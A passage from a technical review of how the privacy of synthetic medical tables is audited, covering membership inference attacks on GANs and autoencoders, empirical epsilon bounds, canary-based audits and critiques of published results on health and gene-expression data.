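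Most developers, however, summarize how far the synthetic rows are from the training records across the whole table instead of running an attack, often using records the generator never received as a comparison. *Fidelity and Privacy of Synthetic Medical Data* (2021) used such a check for copied records on four medical tables and reported disclosure risks between 0.0% and 0.258%. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) attributes this practice partly to the membership attacks of the time, which needed unrealistic knowledge or were too weak to distinguish between generators.

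The same paper objects that the summaries report a mean or a 5th percentile, so they cannot protect the worst-off patient. They also raise false alarms where patients are alike, since a synthetic healthy 30-year-old will match many real ones without depending on any of them. *The DCR Delusion* (2025), whose title refers to "distance to closest record", describes a leak that the summaries missed. CTGAN's output revealed a person in the Adult census data through a value that only that person had, but the synthetic rows stayed far from the person's record because the other columns dominated the distance.

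The evidence on whether distance summaries track attack results is mixed. Ward and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.225 between a distance summary and the best attack's AUC over 48 datasets and nine generators, so the summary explains about 5% of the variation. Fantino and colleagues found that the two usually rose together, mainly because Mixup, a method that blends pairs of real rows, did badly on both. *Membership Inference over Diffusion-models-based Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025) also found some agreement for diffusion models, but notes that only an attack can estimate what share of patients is at risk. A distance summary can probably detect a generator that overfits everywhere, but not one that exposes only a few people.

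One popular summary, the share of synthetic rows that are closer to a training record than to a held-out one, is also easy to misread. A share of 50% is usually taken to mean no leakage, but this holds only if the two groups are the same size. With an 80/20 split, like Fantino and colleagues', about 80% of synthetic rows will be closest to a training record even if the generator copied nobody. Because the hospital computes such summaries from real records without adding noise, publishing them also releases information that ε doesn't cover.

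Pilgram and colleagues consulted a panel of 13 privacy experts, who agreed that nobody should report privacy using similarity measures alone. Distance can still give a quick reason to reject a table, but it should not be used to approve one, as *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) does. The paper tests a release of behavioural health data from AIM, a statistical generator with differential privacy, at ε = 10. It applies the closest-row attack to eight records, finds that the attack does little better than guessing, and concludes that the release is robust against membership inference. The same attack missed nine of Annamalai and colleagues' 16 violations, so its failure here is weak support for that conclusion.

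### Which patients to attack

Suppose an attack identifies 10 of a hospital's 1,000 patients with certainty and can only guess about the other 990. Its AUC over all patients is 0.505, so it appears to do little better than random guessing.

Fantino and colleagues trained generators on 30 random splits of each of three public datasets, attacked a random fifth of the training records, and reported only the AUC. CTGAN and CTAB-GAN+ stayed below 0.6. The researchers concluded that these GANs can produce data for sharing without compromising confidentiality, and took the result as support for leaving out differential privacy. The study's main weakness is that an average over random records cannot rule out a few exposed people. Stadler and colleagues had found one Texas patient whom CTGAN exposed almost completely.

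Hafner and Sun describe the alternative, which is to fix one target record and train many generators with and without it. This measures the risk for that patient rather than an average. Choosing the target is difficult. Annamalai and colleagues first used a published method for spotting vulnerable records to pick 100 candidates from the table. They then ran a small attack on each candidate, with 64 repetitions, and kept the one with the highest AUC for the full audit. A hospital without such software could start with the patients whose nearest neighbours in the real table are furthest away, plus anyone with a unique category or an extreme value.

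The AUC from the small attacks should never be the reported result. With 32 runs that include the target and 32 that don't, chance typically moves the AUC by about 0.07 in either direction. The highest AUC among 100 candidate targets would be around 0.68 even if the generator leaked nothing. The chosen target therefore needs a second test on newly trained generators.

Pilgram and colleagues' panel recommends against scoring only preselected "vulnerable" records, because the most exposed patients may not be among them. Hafner and Sun explain that a record's exposure depends on how much the output changes when it is added to the training data. A record that is hard for the model to fit may be equally hard to fit whether or not it was in the training data, so it looks like an outlier but reveals little. A GAN's developer also cannot predict which columns the model will learn well, so an outlier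 in an unexpected column may go untested.

An auditor who wants to show that a program is broken needs only one exposed patient, and will find one faster by preselecting patients who seem vulnerable. But a hospital that wants to state the risk to its patients has to score all of them. Training a separate set of 64 generators for each of Vanderbilt's 20,499 patients would require about 1.3 million in total, which is impractical.

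Sharing the shadow models among patients makes the computation manageable. The hospital trains, say, 200 generators, each on a random half of its patients. Each patient is then in about 100 of the training tables and out of the other 100, so the hospital can use the same 200 generators to test everyone. The attack is somewhat weaker because the other patients also change from one generator to the next, which adds noise to the comparison. Generators trained on half the patients may also leak more than the one the hospital releases.

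Measuring leakage about patients whose data is spread over several tables requires a different attack. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Synthetic Data Under Conservative Threat Models* (Ward, 2026) shows that attacks on one table at a time underestimate the leakage about a person when a hospital releases linked tables, such as patients, admissions and prescriptions.

### Why the AUC is not enough

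The AUC is the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member. It weights all false-positive rates equally, including those at which the attack labels half of the non-members as members, but a real attacker would rather identify a few members correctly.

Two attacks can both have an AUC of 0.55 and differ greatly in the harm they do. One might identify 10% of the training patients with certainty and guess about the rest, while the other raises every training patient's score slightly. At a false positive rate of 1%, the first has a true positive rate of 10.9% and the second only 1.6%. Reporting the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1% or less, alongside the AUC, distinguishes the two.

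Studies of medical data often report the F1 score instead, which combines precision (the share of accusations that are right) with the true positive rate. It depends heavily on how many of the tested people are members. If half are, an attacker who accuses everyone gets an F1 of 0.67 without looking at the synthetic data. Pilgram and colleagues therefore recommend a relative score:

F_rel = (F1 − F_naive) / (1 − F_naive)

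F_naive is the F1 score from guessing alone. An attack with an F1 of 0.70 can have an F_rel of only 0.10. The panel could not agree whether 0.2 is a sensible limit for F_rel.

Precision also depends on whom the attacker suspects. Pilgram and colleagues simulated a synthetic dataset based on 1,000 of the 2,172 young people with HIV in Ottawa, a city with 322,835 young people. If an attack with a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 1% were run on the young people with HIV, about 98% of those it flagged as members would be members. If it were run on all young people in the city with the same false positive rate, only 13% would be. The usual test draws its non-members from young people with HIV, so it assumes the attacker already knows the diagnosis. That is the right way to test the differential privacy guarantee, but it can exaggerate how confidently a neighbour could infer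 HIV from the published table.

### How many records and how many runs

Most attack evaluations use too few non-members. With 100 members and 100 non-members, the 95% margin of error for an AUC near 0.5 is about ±0.08, so an AUC of 0.55 could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 of each, the margin is about ±0.025.

Estimating a low false positive rate precisely takes many non-members. If an attack accuses 1 of 100 non-members, the true false positive rate could be anywhere from 0.03% to 5.4%. With 10 accusations among 1,000 non-members, the range narrows to 0.5% to 1.8%. When the test is for a single target, each non-member is a separate training run without the target, so audits train thousands of generators.

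The problem affects some of Ward and colleagues' figures. They report the best attack's true positive rate at zero false positives, and conclude that each type of generator makes 2% to 5% of its training records perfectly detectable. But in their set-up, a table of 500 rows leaves only 50 non-members. A random score would rank about 2% of members above all 50, and the best of ten unrelated random scores would rank nearly 6% above them. Part of the leakage reported for small tables may therefore be due to chance.

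Another of Ward and colleagues' results is hard to explain by chance. For PATE-GAN at ε = 1, the same measure averaged 2.7% over all datasets but 19% over the ten with the most leakage. They used synthcity's PATE-GAN, which has the faults that Ganev and colleagues found, so the result is stronger evidence about that implementation than about how much leakage a valid ε of 1 allows. Ward and colleagues interpreted it as a weakness of differential privacy in the worst cases.

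The number of training runs matters as well as the number of records. Scoring a thousand patients against one synthetic table measures the risk of that table, but another run of the same program might expose different people. Pilgram and colleagues want studies to report both the result for the table that the hospital will release and the average and spread over several tables from the same generator. Fantino and colleagues' results varied more between data splits on their two smaller datasets, which suggests that small clinics need more runs than large hospitals.

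An auditor should also try several attacks. In Ward and colleagues' benchmark, the most successful attack, Gen-LRA, had the best AUC in only about a quarter of cases, and every other attack was best in at least one case. Gen-LRA measures how much more probable the synthetic rows become when the target is added to the reference data. The highest of many scores is biased upwards, as with the 100 candidates, so the auditor should pick the winning attack on one set of generators and measure it on another.

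### A stronger attack on the same data

Tucker, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Privacy of Synthetic Gene Expression Data*, show how much a result can depend on the attack. They took part in a challenge in which one team released synthetic data and red teams tried to find out whose records had been used to produce it. The real data recorded the activity of 978 genes in 4,323 patients across ten types of cancer. The generator was a conditional variational autoencoder, a neural network but not a GAN, without differential privacy.

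The baseline attack compares a patient's distance to the nearest synthetic record with the distance to the nearest of 824 reference patients. After tuning, it reached an AUC of 0.825 and a true positive rate of 38% at a 1% false positive rate. DOMIAS had an AUC of 0.48 on the same data, no better than guessing.

The attack improved when Tucker and colleagues found the 100 directions in which the synthetic and reference records varied most and removed them from every record before measuring distances. On the full cohort, such directions account for about 91% of the variation. Most of the variation between these patients reflects their type of cancer, which any good generator reproduces whether or not a particular patient was in the training data. A patient's individual traits are easier to detect in what remains. The AUC rose to 0.895 and the true positive rate to 60%.

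The size of the gain is uncertain because the baseline figure is an average over three target generators and uses shadow models, whereas the higher figure comes from a single random split without shadow models. Tucker and colleagues call the higher results indicative and want them confirmed.

The method also failed on a second cohort of 1,089 breast cancer patients with no reference data, where the AUC stayed at 0.717 and the true positive rate fell from 20% to 15%. Comparing each patient only with synthetic patients of the same cancer subtype raised the true positive rate from 20% to 33%, although the AUC fell slightly. A study that reported only the AUC would therefore have rejected the attack that identified more members.

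One of their failed attempts shows the risk of tuning an attack on a single run. They searched 86,098 configurations for groups of biologically related genes that would improve the attack. The best group, which had 63 genes, did well on the run used for the search but worse than the baseline on other runs in both cohorts.

Tucker and colleagues attribute most of the difference between the cohorts to the reference data. If they are right, a synthetic table that resists attack today may become easier to attack as public collections of gene data grow.

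## Estimating a lower bound on epsilon from attack results

An attack produces a count of right and wrong guesses, which a hospital can't compare directly with the ε claimed for its software. An audit converts this count into the empirical epsilon, ε_emp, which is the smallest ε that would allow so few errors.

### The audit procedure

1. The auditor fixes two tables that differ in one record, such as a clinic's table with and without its 94-year-old patient.
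2. The auditor trains many generators on each table, with the same program and settings but fresh random numbers.
3. The attack gives every generator a score.
4. On some of the generators, the auditor chooses the threshold above which the attacker guesses "in".
5. On the remaining generators, the auditor counts the false positives and the false negatives.
6. The auditor computes an upper confidence bound for each error rate, written ᾱ for false positives and β̄ for false negatives.
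7. The auditor converts the two bounds into ε_emp.

The conversion solves the two differential privacy inequalities for ε:

ε_emp = ln((1 − ᾱ − δ) / β̄) or ln((1 − β̄ − δ) / ᾱ)

The auditor takes the larger value, or 0 if both are negative.

The other records have to stay the same in every run. Hafner and Sun point out that if those records vary, the attacker faces more uncertainty and the leakage looks smaller than it is. Step 4 needs its own generators because a threshold looks better on the scores the auditor used to choose it.

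Step 6 accounts for the possibility that the attack did well by chance. Suppose the auditor plays 400 games with the record and 400 without, where a game is one training run and one guess, and the attack never errs. The true error rates could still be above zero, so the auditor uses an upper bound for each. The usual choice is the Clopper-Pearson bound, the highest error rate that would produce a result this good at least 2.5% of the time. For 400 games without an error, it is 1 − 0.025^(1/400), or about 0.0092. Using 0.0092 for both rates in the formula gives a lower bound on ε of ln(0.9908/0.0092), or about 4.7. With this many games, the audit cannot report a higher value even if the generator publishes the patient's record in full. Auditors call this limit the maximum auditable ε.

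Annamalai and colleagues tested the old DataSynthesizer program, whose true ε was twice the claimed one. They used 2,000 generators, about 1,000 for each table, so the largest lower bound on ε they could obtain was about 5.6. When the claimed ε was 4, they could therefore show that the program was faulty but not that its true ε was 8.

A correct program can also fail an audit by chance, in up to 5% of cases at this confidence level. Someone who runs 24 audits and treats every ε_emp above the claimed ε as a violation should therefore expect about one false alarm. Annamalai and colleagues got an ε_emp of 2.01 for Hazy's PrivBayes at a claimed ε of 2. They did not count this as a violation because the standard deviation between repetitions was 0.35.

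Some auditors replace Clopper-Pearson bounds with Bayesian intervals, which usually give a higher ε_emp from the same number of runs. Ganev and colleagues mainly used Clopper-Pearson in their PATE-GAN audit because Bayesian intervals may not give a statistically valid lower bound. Annamalai and colleagues found that, with 2,000 test generators, the choice between the two methods changes the maximum auditable ε by only 0.51.

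### The tighter conversion through Gaussian DP

Suppose an attack makes both kinds of error 16% of the time, and set the confidence bounds aside for the moment. The general formula gives ln(0.84/0.16), or about 1.7. If the program is known to add Gaussian noise, the same error rates imply a much larger ε. The auditor first computes the distance between the two bell curves:

μ_emp = Φ⁻¹(1 − ᾱ) − Φ⁻¹(β̄)

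Here that distance, μ, is 2, which gives a Gaussian release an ε of 10 at δ = 0.00001. With Gaussian noise, one point on the error curve determines the whole curve, including the rare outputs that nearly prove membership. The general formula gives no information about those outputs.

The table gives the maximum auditable ε for an attack that never errs, at δ = 0.00001.

| Games with the record, and again without | Upper bound on each error rate | Highest ε_emp, general formula | Highest ε_emp, Gaussian DP |
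|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.154 | 1.7 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.036 | 3.3 | 21 |
| 400 | 0.0092 | 4.7 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 0.0037 | 5.6 | 36 |

To reach a lower bound of 10 on epsilon with the general formula, an attacker would need about 81,000 games on each side without an error. Real attacks on a correct program make errors, and Annamalai and colleagues put the requirement in the millions.

The Gaussian conversion is valid only if the program's noise is Gaussian. PATE-GAN and PrivBayes use Laplace noise, so auditors have to use the general formula for them. The conversion also gives inflated estimates when a fault bypasses the noise. For the competition version of DPWGAN, the ε_emp of 35.8 at a claimed ε of 0.1 is almost the maximum for 1,000 games per side, but it does not establish that the true ε is at least 35.8. From the same games, the general formula could establish a lower bound of at most 5.6.

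### The audit of DPWGAN

Each experiment by Annamalai and colleagues used 10,000 trained generators: 6,000 to train the attack, 2,000 to choose the threshold and 2,000 to count errors. They rotated these roles five times to see how much the result varied. On a 32-core server, 10,000 runs took 4 hours 8 minutes for the competition version of DPWGAN and 14 hours 18 minutes for that of MST, but the tables were small. If a hospital's GAN took an hour to train on one graphics card, training 10,000 of them on that card would take almost 14 months.

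For DPWGAN, attacks that used only the synthetic table gave an ε_emp of about 0 at claimed ε values of 1 and 4. At a claimed ε of 4, the Querybased attack still gave about 0 when Annamalai and colleagues replaced the ordinary 1,000-row table with tiny ones designed to make the target stand out. An attack that also used the final discriminator's score for the target gave an ε_emp that fell well short of the claimed ε.

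They then let the attacker interfere with training, using a method from *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023), which audits classifiers. Whenever the target is in the batch, the attacker replaces its gradient with a "canary" that is zero in every entry except one, where it equals the clipping norm C. The canary passes through clipping unchanged and contributes as much as any patient is allowed to. After each update, the attacker records how far the matching weight moved, and adds up these movements over the run.

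The sum is a strong test because the noise in a single entry is small. Over T steps with sampling rate q, the target adds about TqC to the entry, while the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of σC√T. The sums with and without the target therefore differ by about q√T/σ standard deviations. The ε from the privacy accounting depends on the same quantity, so the attacker obtains nearly all the information that could leak under that accounting.

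| Claimed ε | ε_emp with inserted gradients | Typical ε_emp for the best possible attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.88 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 8.31 | 8.9 |

The last column is calculated for a correct program with exactly Gaussian noise, δ = 0.00001 and 1,000 test games on each side. At a claimed ε of 1, even the best attack errs 45% of the time. The confidence bounds raise that to almost 48%, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. The confidence bounds alone would explain most of the large gap between the measured and claimed values. More test games would probably bring ε_emp closer to the claimed value, while a better attack could raise it only slightly.

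These results are evidence that the program's noise and clipping work correctly at the settings tested. They don't cover code outside the discriminator's updates, and the same attack failed to detect that this program's stopping time leaks information about the data.

### Why the synthetic table seems to leak so little

At a claimed ε of 4, the attack that inserts gradients gives a lower bound of 2.88, while the attack that uses only the synthetic table gives about 0. The guarantee has to cover the stronger attack. In their survey of auditing, Annamalai and colleagues explain that the analysis of DP-SGD assumes every intermediate model is public because researchers still have limited ability to prove guarantees without that assumption. The guarantee also has to hold for the worst possible table. A hospital's release reveals far less, since outsiders see only some rows from the final generator,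 which was trained on ordinary patients, and don't know the random latent codes used to produce them.

ε may overstate the risk for a hospital that publishes only a generated table, and some theory supports this reading. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) proves, under some assumptions, that rows from a GAN trained without noise already satisfy a form of differential privacy. For n generated rows and m training records, δ is on the order of (n/m) / (ε(1 − e^(−ε))), or about 1.6 × n/m at ε = 1, up to an unspecified constant. A clinic that publishes as many rows as it has patients gets a δ above 1, which guarantees nothing. Publishing a single row from 50,000 patients gives a δ of about 0.00003. The theorem may explain why attacks on a few rows fail, but it doesn't support releasing a table of useful size.

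In *Privacy Amplification Through Synthetic Data*, Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues (2025) studied linear regression trained with privacy noise, where exact answers are possible. If the attacker can choose the model's random input, a single synthetic record can leak as much as the whole model. The release leaks less if the inputs are random and secret and the number of released records is small compared with the size of the model. A company that lets customers choose a generator's latent codes therefore can't count on this extra protection.

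A follow-up by Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues (2026), *Privacy Amplification Persists under Unlimited Synthetic Data Release*, removes the limit on the number of rows for linear generators, which multiply random inputs by a table of weights. Unlimited rows reveal how the columns vary together, but many different weight tables produce the same pattern, so the attacker never learns the weights themselves. When one patient moves the weights only slightly, the leakage from the rows is at most a fraction

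2R² / (2R² + d − 1)

of the leakage from the weights. Here d is the number of random inputs, and R is the size of the weights measured in units of the privacy noise. With d = 10 and R = 1, the fraction is 18%. With R = 10, it is 96%. The benefit is greatest when noise swamps the weights, which is also when the generator has learned least. Without a limit on R, the authors prove that there is no general gain at all.

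They also trained variational autoencoders with DP-SGD on a table of three yes-or-no columns. Only eight different rows are possible, so the synthetic table amounts to eight counts, and an attacker who has trained thousands of shadow models can make almost perfect use of them. The attack's AUC soon stopped rising as they released more rows, and it was lower for models with more latent inputs. This is the best evidence that a table can leak less than its model, because a weak attack is unlikely to explain the result. But the experiment tested autoencoders, not GANs, and it doesn't prove a guarantee for autoencoders.

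The other reading is that table-only attacks, or the way auditors score them, are still weak. Ganev, Annamalai and Kulynych (2026) give a reason to suspect this in *Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM*. Earlier audits of MST had reported an ε_emp of 0 at a claimed ε of 1. They found that choosing the threshold with the highest estimated leakage is unstable. This can set the threshold so low that the attacker guesses "in" for almost everyone, and the estimate then drops to zero on new generators. Choosing the threshold with the largest attacker's advantage avoids this. The DPWGAN audit picked the threshold with the highest ε_emp, so its zeros may partly have the same cause.

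With the better threshold, Ganev and colleagues measured a μ_emp of about 0.43 for MST and AIM, against a theoretical 0.45. They trained 10,000 generators, half on a table of ten identical rows and half on the same table plus an eleventh row that differed in every column. The program measured only single-column counts, a simplification that made MST and AIM the same algorithm. The attacker received those noisy counts as well as the synthetic rows, so the result doesn't show that the rows alone would have been enough.

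The audit used ε = 1 with δ = 0.01. That δ is far too large for a patient table, but it makes the audit easier, because at δ = 0.00001 the same ε allows a μ of only 0.27. The audit's lower bound is also Bayesian, so it may hold less often than its stated confidence level.

In *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, Ganev, Doroshenko and colleagues (October 2026) extended the method to a version of AIM that automatically selects which combinations of columns to measure. They again trained 10,000 models and got a μ_emp of 0.50 against a limit of 0.53.

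Neither audit included a GAN. According to the April paper, the method should extend to other generators with Gaussian noise. The conversion through μ carries over, since the DPWGAN audit had already used it. Getting close to the limit will be harder for a GAN. MST's private information is a short list of noisy counts that an attacker can read directly, while a GAN's passes through thousands of updates to the discriminator and then into the generator. For a GAN trained with DP-SGD, inserting gradients is still the attack supported by evidence.

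Under either reading, a hospital cannot state a smaller ε for a table than for the model. No theorem cited here gives a smaller ε for a GAN that releases a useful number of rows.

### Audits with one or a few training runs

DP-SGD adds fresh noise at every step, so an auditor can treat one training run as thousands of small experiments. Annamalai and colleagues' survey describes an audit that tests each step separately and needs only two runs. The auditor must be able to change the training code and observe every noisy update.

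Another approach puts many canaries into a single run. The auditor prepares, for example, 1,000 artificial records and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it. After training, the attacker guesses which ones were included and may skip the doubtful cases. If δ = 0 and ε = 1, each guess can be right at most 73% of the time, so 81 right answers out of 100 guesses would refute a claim that ε = 1 with 95% confidence. Even 100 right answers would show only that ε is at least 3.5 at the same confidence level. The maximum auditable ε therefore still applies, but it depends on the number of guesses instead of the number of runs.

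This saving makes the audit less accurate, as *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) notes. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) reports one-run audits of an image classifier at a claimed ε of 10. In one comparison of canary designs, the best average lower bound over 15 runs was 0.98, with a standard deviation of 0.38. At a claimed ε of 1, all the methods gave bounds close to zero. A faulty program could pass an audit this loose even if its true ε were several times the claimed value.

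*Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gets a higher lower bound by using a score for each canary instead of a yes-or-no guess. The score is the sum of the noisy updates in the canary's direction, as in the DPWGAN audit. The method fits one bell curve to the scores of the included canaries and another to the rest, then calculates the lower bound from how much the curves overlap. For an image classifier with a claimed ε of 8, it gave a lower bound of about 6.7 from one run, compared with 4.7 and 3.3 for two earlier one-run methods.

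The discriminator of a DP-SGD GAN has the same kind of noisy updates, so this method should work there too. A discriminator with 100,000 weights also has enough to give each of 1,000 canaries a separate weight. But the published results are for classifiers, and in 2024 Annamalai and colleagues considered it unclear how to apply one-run audits to generative models. PATE-GAN has no noisy gradients to observe, so it would need a different test. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) audits private evolution, another method for generating synthetic data, but it still needs many trials for a tight result and leaves one-run audits to future work.

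Auditing a single run also can't reveal a reused random seed, because the noise looks normal within one run, and inserting gradients can't reveal a metadata leak. A developer who adopts one-run audits should still run the quick checks for these faults.

*Phantoms and Disclosures* (Amin, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that requires neither repeated training nor access to the model. The data owner splits the records at random, trains on one part and holds out the other. The auditor looks for rare details from either part that appear in the synthetic data. Details from the held-out part are "phantoms", which the generator must have produced by chance or from general patterns. In one test on financial text, 271 of 763 apparent leaks of personal details were phantoms.

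For a patient table, the rare details could be combinations of three diagnosis codes that only one patient has. Suppose a clinic holds out half of its patients from training, and 40 such combinations, each from a different patient, appear in the synthetic rows. Chance would split them about evenly between training and held-out patients, so if 30 belong to training patients and 10 to held-out ones, the generator has almost certainly learned something about individuals. With 95% confidence, the true share from training patients is at least 61%, so ε_emp is ln(0.61/0.39), or about 0.45.

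The method works with any generator, including a GAN, but Amin and colleagues tested it on text. It can only detect the kinds of detail that the auditor thought to count. Ponomareva and colleagues note that auditing data instead of a model gives a result for only one synthetic table. A hospital that publishes a new table every month therefore has to repeat the audit each time and add up the leakage over all its releases.

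## Attack results on medical data

The papers that introduced differentially private GANs for patient tables contain almost no attack results. Xie and colleagues ran no attack on DPGAN in 2018, and Fang, Dhami and Kersting ran none on DP-CTGAN in 2022. The DP-CGANS paper reports distances between synthetic and real rows, which can miss a patient who is identifiable from one rare value. All three groups may have thought that a stated ε made attacks unnecessary. Most of the evidence on medical data comes from later studies designed mainly to compare generators, not to test differential privacy.

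### Health records in 2022 and 2023

Yan and colleagues used the Washington and Vanderbilt records to attack DPGAN, four GANs without DP, and a simple baseline that draws each column separately. They set DPGAN's ε to 10,000 to avoid generating synthetic data of little or no use. An ε that large puts no practical limit on an attacker, and even that figure is uncertain because their DPGAN clips weights instead of gradients.

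Their attacker knows all of a target's values and guesses that the target was in the training data if any synthetic row lies within a Euclidean distance of 2. In the Washington table, where every column is yes-or-no, a row that close can differ from the target in at most three columns, so it would have to reproduce nearly all of a typical patient's 30 codes. But a patient with only two codes is within this distance of any synthetic person of the same sex and race who has no codes. The attack therefore tends to guess that healthy people were in the training data whether or not they were, and to miss sick people who were.

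The highest score was an F1 of 0.276, for EMR-WGAN, a GAN without DP. Yan and colleagues consider this low because it falls in the bottom third of the range from 0 to 1. But about 70% of the targets were in the training data, so guessing that every target was in it would score 0.82. An attacker could score 0.276 by picking 17% of the targets at random, or by identifying 16% of the training patients with no false positives, which would be a serious leak.

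DPGAN ranked no better than WGAN, the same design without noise, for any of three intended uses on either table. Yan and colleagues conclude that DP brought little benefit in their settings, but their comparison can't show much benefit, because ε = 10,000 guarantees hardly any protection. It does show a loss of data quality. On the Washington data, DPGAN preserved the correlations between columns worst of all the models, and more than half of its synthetic prostate cancer patients were women. The baseline, which ignores every relationship between columns, had the lowest membership risk.

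Li, Cairns and colleagues (2023), in *Generating synthetic mixed-type longitudinal electronic health records for artificial intelligent applications*, introduced EHR-M-GAN, which generates 24 hours of vital signs, laboratory values and treatments for each intensive-care patient. They trained it on three databases with 141,488 patients in total, and ran their membership inference attack on the MIMIC-III database, which has 28,344 patients, against a model trained without DP. When the model trained on 90% of the available training data, the attack was 52.7% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. With only 20% of the data, accuracy rose to 62.4%, and the attack identified 73% of the training patients. If half the targets were members, it also wrongly flagged about 48% of non-members. The attack is still weak, but the result suggests that models trained on data from small clinics leak more.

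Li and colleagues also trained EHR-M-GAN with DP, but they tested that version only for usefulness. At ε = 4, a classifier trained on its synthetic data predicted the use of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) with an AUC of 0.714. The AUC was 0.725 without DP and 0.841 with real training data. If the privacy guarantee is sound, that protection lowered the AUC by only 0.011.

There are two reasons to doubt the privacy guarantee of the DP version of EHR-M-GAN. Its δ was as high as 0.001, about 28 times the usual ceiling of 1/n for 28,344 patients. EHR-M-GAN also trains autoencoders directly on the patients' records and later uses their decoders to produce the synthetic data, so the stated ε covers the release only if the noise covers that first stage as well. An attack on the DP version could have tested this.

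### Eleven generators on cancer gene data

*Community benchmarking of generative models for privacy-preserving synthetic bulk RNA-seq data generation* (Öztürk, Afonja and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 generators in a benchmark that grew out of a public challenge. The data are activity levels of 978 genes in tumour samples, one per patient, from a cohort of 1,094 breast cancer patients and another of 5,222 patients with 12 types of cancer. The researchers set aside 824 people from the larger cohort as reference data for attackers. They trained each generator on four-fifths of the remaining patients and used the last fifth as non-members. They did this five times, leaving out a different fifth each time.

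The challenge had invited teams to attack the synthetic data, but none submitted a valid attack, so the organisers used seven standard ones, including GAN-Leaks, DOMIAS and LOGAN. Four of the seven had access to only the synthetic table, and the other three also had access to the reference patients. The organisers scored every patient rather than selecting outliers, used no shadow models, and reported the most successful attack on each generator. The most successful attack varied by generator and cohort.

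The only private GAN was DP-CTGAN, in a version that uses the SmartNoise library. It was unstable or failed at any ε below 45, so Öztürk and colleagues ran it at 50. The cause was preprocessing, which uses part of the privacy budget to estimate a range for each of the 978 gene columns. This is the right way to avoid the metadata leak, but under simple addition, even ε = 0.05 per gene totals 48.9 before the GAN starts training. With Gaussian noise, an ε of 50 allows an almost perfect attack.

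The table lists the attack scores and three measures of synthetic data quality. Relative F1 is the F1 score of a classifier trained on synthetic rows divided by the score of one trained on real rows. Both classifiers predict cancer type (or breast cancer subtype) and are tested on real patients. Coverage is the share of held-out real patients who have at least one synthetic row nearby. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart the real and synthetic distributions are, and is 0 when they are identical. Each quality column gives the breast cancer cohort first and the larger cohort second.

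| Generator | ε | Best attack's AUC | Relative F1 | Coverage | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTGAN | none | about 0.5 | 0.33 / 0.09 | 0.99 / 0.37 | 0.094 / 0.087 |
| DP-CTGAN | 50 | about 0.5 | 0.31 / 0.08 | 0 / 0 | 1.120 / 0.906 |
| WGAN-GP, a Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty | none | up to 0.57 | 0.94 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.033 / 0.014 |
| CVAE, a conditional variational autoencoder | none | up to 0.91 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.024 / 0.026 |
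| DP-CVAE | 4 | about 0.5 | 0.47 / 0.78 | 0 / 0 | 0.266 / 0.115 |
| DP-PGM, a statistical generator with noisy counts | 4 | about 0.5 | 0.85 / 0.91 | 0.01 / 0 | 0.013 / 0.008 |
| MVN, one multivariate bell curve per cancer type | none | up to 0.57 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.35 / 0.28 | 0.019 / 0.009 |

The attack found equally little leakage from DP-CTGAN and from CTGAN trained without noise, so it does not show whether differential privacy added any protection. Neither model had learned the data. For the larger cohort, classifiers trained on CTGAN's synthetic rows reached 9% of the F1 score of classifiers trained on real data, and neither model reproduced any of the differences in gene activity between cancer types. DP-CTGAN's general quality was even worse. Its synthetic patients were nearly identical to one another, with about 3% of the real variance in scores for groups of related genes.

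Öztürk and colleagues also warn that the apparent resistance of both models may reflect limited learning rather than protection. They suspect that CTGAN, which is designed for tables with mixed column types, works poorly on 978 continuous columns. WGAN-GP learned the same data well, so the problem is not with GANs in general. It would have been the natural choice for DP training, but the benchmark has no private version of it.

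The autoencoder results are more informative. Against the ordinary CVAE, the best attack had an AUC of up to 0.91, so the attacks could clearly detect leakage when there was some. Against DP-CVAE at ε = 4, which has the same architecture, the AUC was back at about 0.5. DP training removed a signal that the attacks had found, but it also lowered the relative F1 from 0.98 to 0.47 in the breast cancer cohort and from 0.99 to 0.78 in the larger one. An ε of 4 with Gaussian noise would allow an AUC of about 0.74, so the guarantee alone doesn't explain a score as low as 0.5. At ε = 50, where the guarantee excludes almost nothing, the attack scores were only slightly higher.

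Two other programs in the benchmark are private only in a loose sense. One team trained a diffusion model using DP-SGD with a noise multiplier of 0.00001, which preserves accuracy but gives no meaningful privacy guarantee, and the organisers rightly counted it as non-private. DP-PGM has a stated ε of 4, but it sorts each gene's values into four bins whose boundaries are computed from the patients' data without noise, and the privacy accounting omits this step. DP-PGM also loses the relationships between genes. Its synthetic data for the breast cancer cohort contained no strongly correlated gene pairs, although a subtype classifier still worked fairly well.

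Across all 11 generators, those that produced more useful data also tended to have higher attack scores, and this correlation was statistically significant in the larger cohort. The pattern is rough, with only 11 points, and the statistical generators partly depart from it. It still makes a low attack score ambiguous, because a generator can easily get one by learning very little.

### Scores that cannot be right, and a leak the attacks would miss

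Öztürk and colleagues also report true positive rates at a false positive rate of 10%, where DOMIAS was almost perfect against CTGAN and DP-CTGAN. This conflicts with the AUCs, which were near 0.5 for every attack on these generators. An attack that identifies every member while wrongly flagging 10% of non-members must have an AUC of at least 0.9.

Tied scores are a more likely cause of the 100% true positive rate than the one the researchers give. They explain that the generators had collapsed, and that DOMIAS separates members trivially when the synthetic distribution is badly wrong. But the members and non-members come from the same cohort, and a generator that has learned nothing about its patients offers no way to tell them apart. If the attack gives everyone the same score, it can only label everyone as members or no one. A program that looks for the first threshold with at least 10%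 false positives then labels everyone as members and records a true positive rate of 100%.

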